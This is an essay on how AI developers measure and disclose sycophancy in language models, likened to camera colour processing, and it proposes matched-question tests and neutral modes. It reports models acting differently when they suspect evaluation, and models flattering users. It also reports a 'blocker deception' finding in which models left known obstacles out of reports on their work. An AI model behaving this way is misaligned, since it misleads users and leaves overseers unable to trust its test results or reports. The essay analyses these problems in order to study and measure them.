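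Models may also behave differently in tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's November card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read the network's internal activity, and a judge model scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. It gave a high score to 43 per cent of the audit transcripts, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. If a model flatters people less when it suspects a test, the published scores will be too favourable. They could also be too harsh, and the percentage alone is not enough to tell which.

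An overall result is even less informative about sycophancy, because a model can come first overall without coming first in every category. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced the company's best scores to date on the same audit, which combines flattery with risks such as misuse and irreversible actions.

OpenAI published numerical sycophancy scores for GPT-5 in 2025, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no heading for sycophancy in the chapters on model safety, hallucinations and alignment. Those chapters have headings for deception about computer code, for a broken search tool and for behaviour in realistic workplaces. A related result could appear under one of these, but users would have trouble finding it if they wanted to compare the new model's sycophancy with GPT-5's. A few days after publication, OpenAI added a note warning that the absence of observed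 failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Such a report makes the work look better than it is, much as flattery does. But the model may never have been told what the user hoped to hear, so this result can't replace a test of whether models agree with users' beliefs.

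Google also promoted Gemini 3 as less sycophantic when it launched the model in November 2025, but gave no figure in the announcement. Without a figure and a description of the test, readers can't compare that improvement with Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

These companies' headline results don't show how large the effect is for a particular user. The same published average covers someone who asks for recipes and someone who asks whether their family is plotting against them. A more useful report would break down the results by subject, whether the user was right, and whether the model had a stored profile of the user.

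### Rules for behaviour and settings for tone

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec says that its models should not flatter users, and that the factual content of an answer to an objective question should not depend on the user's phrasing. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that Claude should be diplomatic without being dishonest and, in a passage that cheema quotes, that it should behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it.

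Like Google's promise of accurate skin tones, these rules disclose what a company is aiming for but not whether it has succeeded. OpenAI's rule about phrasing is the easiest to check, because an outsider can ask the same question in two ways and see whether the facts in the answers differ.

Tone settings are closer to a camera's picture modes. In late 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT users choose personalities such as Professional, Friendly, Candid and Efficient, and then added separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Users know they have chosen a tone, but they can't tell from the names whether their choice affects accuracy. They may expect "Candid" to correct mistakes, as photographers may expect a camera's "Neutral" mode to give accurate colour.

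Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to sound warm led to more factual errors, and that simply telling it to sound warm did too, to a lesser extent. This is some reason to worry that ChatGPT's Friendly setting is less accurate than the others, but their results do not show that it is. A developer could find out by running the same factual test under every setting, with and without a mistaken belief in the user's message, and could publish the error rates beside the settings.

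### Undoing a colour shift

If a camera always changes colours in the same way, anyone can measure the change by photographing a test card of known colours. In the Kodak example, the chroma of the foliage square rose from 25.9 to 36.3. Dividing by 1.4 restores the original value, and also works for other foliage treated the same way, even if the person correcting it doesn't know why the designer chose 1.4.

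Hue is harder to restore if the camera moves different hues towards the same target. Suppose it halves every hue's distance from 125°, so that 115° becomes 120° and 135° becomes 130°. Doubling the distance undoes the change, but it also doubles any measurement error. If the camera turns every hue in the region to exactly 125°, no correction can recover the original hues.

Strong colours can also exceed what a display can show. With a multiplier of 1.4, chromas of 75 and 90 become 105 and 126. On a display limited to 100, both end up at the same chroma, and the original values can't be recovered from the result. A fixed colour shift is still largely reversible, and an engineer can predict the losses.

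A colour card would not reveal Samsung's moon processing, because the card has no moon on it. To detect the processing, testers had to vary what the software recognised and keep everything else the same, as in the picture with two moons. Phones that treat faces, skies or moons differently don't apply a simple fixed shift, and the adjustments language models make are even less like one.

### Finding a shift that depends on the user

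No single multiplier describes a language model's tendency to agree, because that tendency can depend on the user's belief, how confidently they state it, the subject, and anything the model has stored about them. To measure the effect of one belief, a tester has to ask matched questions. For example, the tester could first ask when to replace a smoke alarm. They could then repeat the question, adding once that the user is sure an alarm lasts until it stops beeping, and once that the user thinks it needs replacing after about ten years, which is the usual advice. Any factual difference between the answers needs an explanation, though the user's belief can sometimes be legitimate evidence.

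One answer to each version is rarely enough, because models usually choose words partly at random. Suppose a model endorses the mistake in 30 per cent of its answers to the plain question and in 40 per cent when the user states the mistaken belief. A person who asks each version once has a 28 per cent chance of seeing the mistake only when the belief is stated (0.4 × 0.7), and an 18 per cent chance of seeing it only in the answer to the plain question (0.3 × 0.6), which would suggest the opposite effect. In the other 54 per cent, both answers endorse the mistake or neither does.

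With 100 answers to each version, the margin of error on the 10-point difference is still about 13 points either way. Bringing it below 7 points takes about 400 answers to each version, or 800 for one belief and one question. Testing 20 subjects, with five beliefs in each and four kinds of user profile, would take 320,000 answers. A developer can automate this, but an ordinary user can't, and the developer's tests will not include that user's exact history.

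Even a precise measurement doesn't recover an unadjusted answer. A camera can save the sensor's readings and render them later, but a chatbot doesn't normally write a plain answer first and then make it agreeable. The user's words influence the model's calculations from the first word of the reply, so there may be no earlier version to save. An earlier checkpoint of the model wouldn't provide an unadjusted answer either, since Yang and colleagues found that base models already tended to side with users.

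### A neutral mode or a second answer

A neutral mode for a chatbot would need a testable definition, like that of Canon's Faithful style, which specifies the lighting and the colours to match. The definition would require the facts in an answer to stay the same when only the user's opinion changes. This would be better than requiring only a plain tone, since a plainly worded answer can still endorse a false belief. Developers would publish how much the facts still change, and would also have to check that the model doesn't contradict users needlessly.

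The other possibility is for the model to answer again without seeing the user's opinion. Weston and Sukhbaatar tested a version of this at Meta in *System 2 Attention* (2023). They had a language model rewrite each prompt to remove opinions and irrelevant material, then answer the rewritten prompt. On factual questions with an added opinion, this raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 62.8 to 80.3 per cent. The model scored 82.0 per cent on the same questions without the added opinion, so rewriting the prompts recovered about nine tenths of the lost accuracy.

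That is a strong result, but the conditions suited the method. The questions had definite answers and were easy to separate from the opinions, and the model is now old. In an ordinary conversation, a belief may be part of the question, as in "Why do alarms last until they stop beeping?" A model that rewrites the prompt can leave such a belief in place, or remove a fact that the answer depends on.

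A chatbot could also show both answers when their facts differ. Unlike silently replacing one with the other, this would let the user see that their opinion might have mattered. Random variation in the answers would cause some false alarms, though this matters less when the effect is large. If a model endorsed a mistake 5 per cent of the time without the user's belief and 90 per cent with it, a single pair of answers would show the difference in about 86 per cent of cases.

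Users who see two answers can still choose the flattering one, and people in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' experiments rated flattering answers more highly. A label such as "answered without your opinion" might help, but researchers would have to test whether it improves users' decisions, not just whether users like it.

For personal conflicts, the user's account is often the only evidence, so the model would have nothing to answer without it. The user can instead retell the story from the other person's side, as a model did in the ELEPHANT study, and check whether the chatbot now supports that person. If it clears both people, its support was poor evidence of who was right. The user still doesn't have an impartial verdict, and for some quarrels there may not be one.
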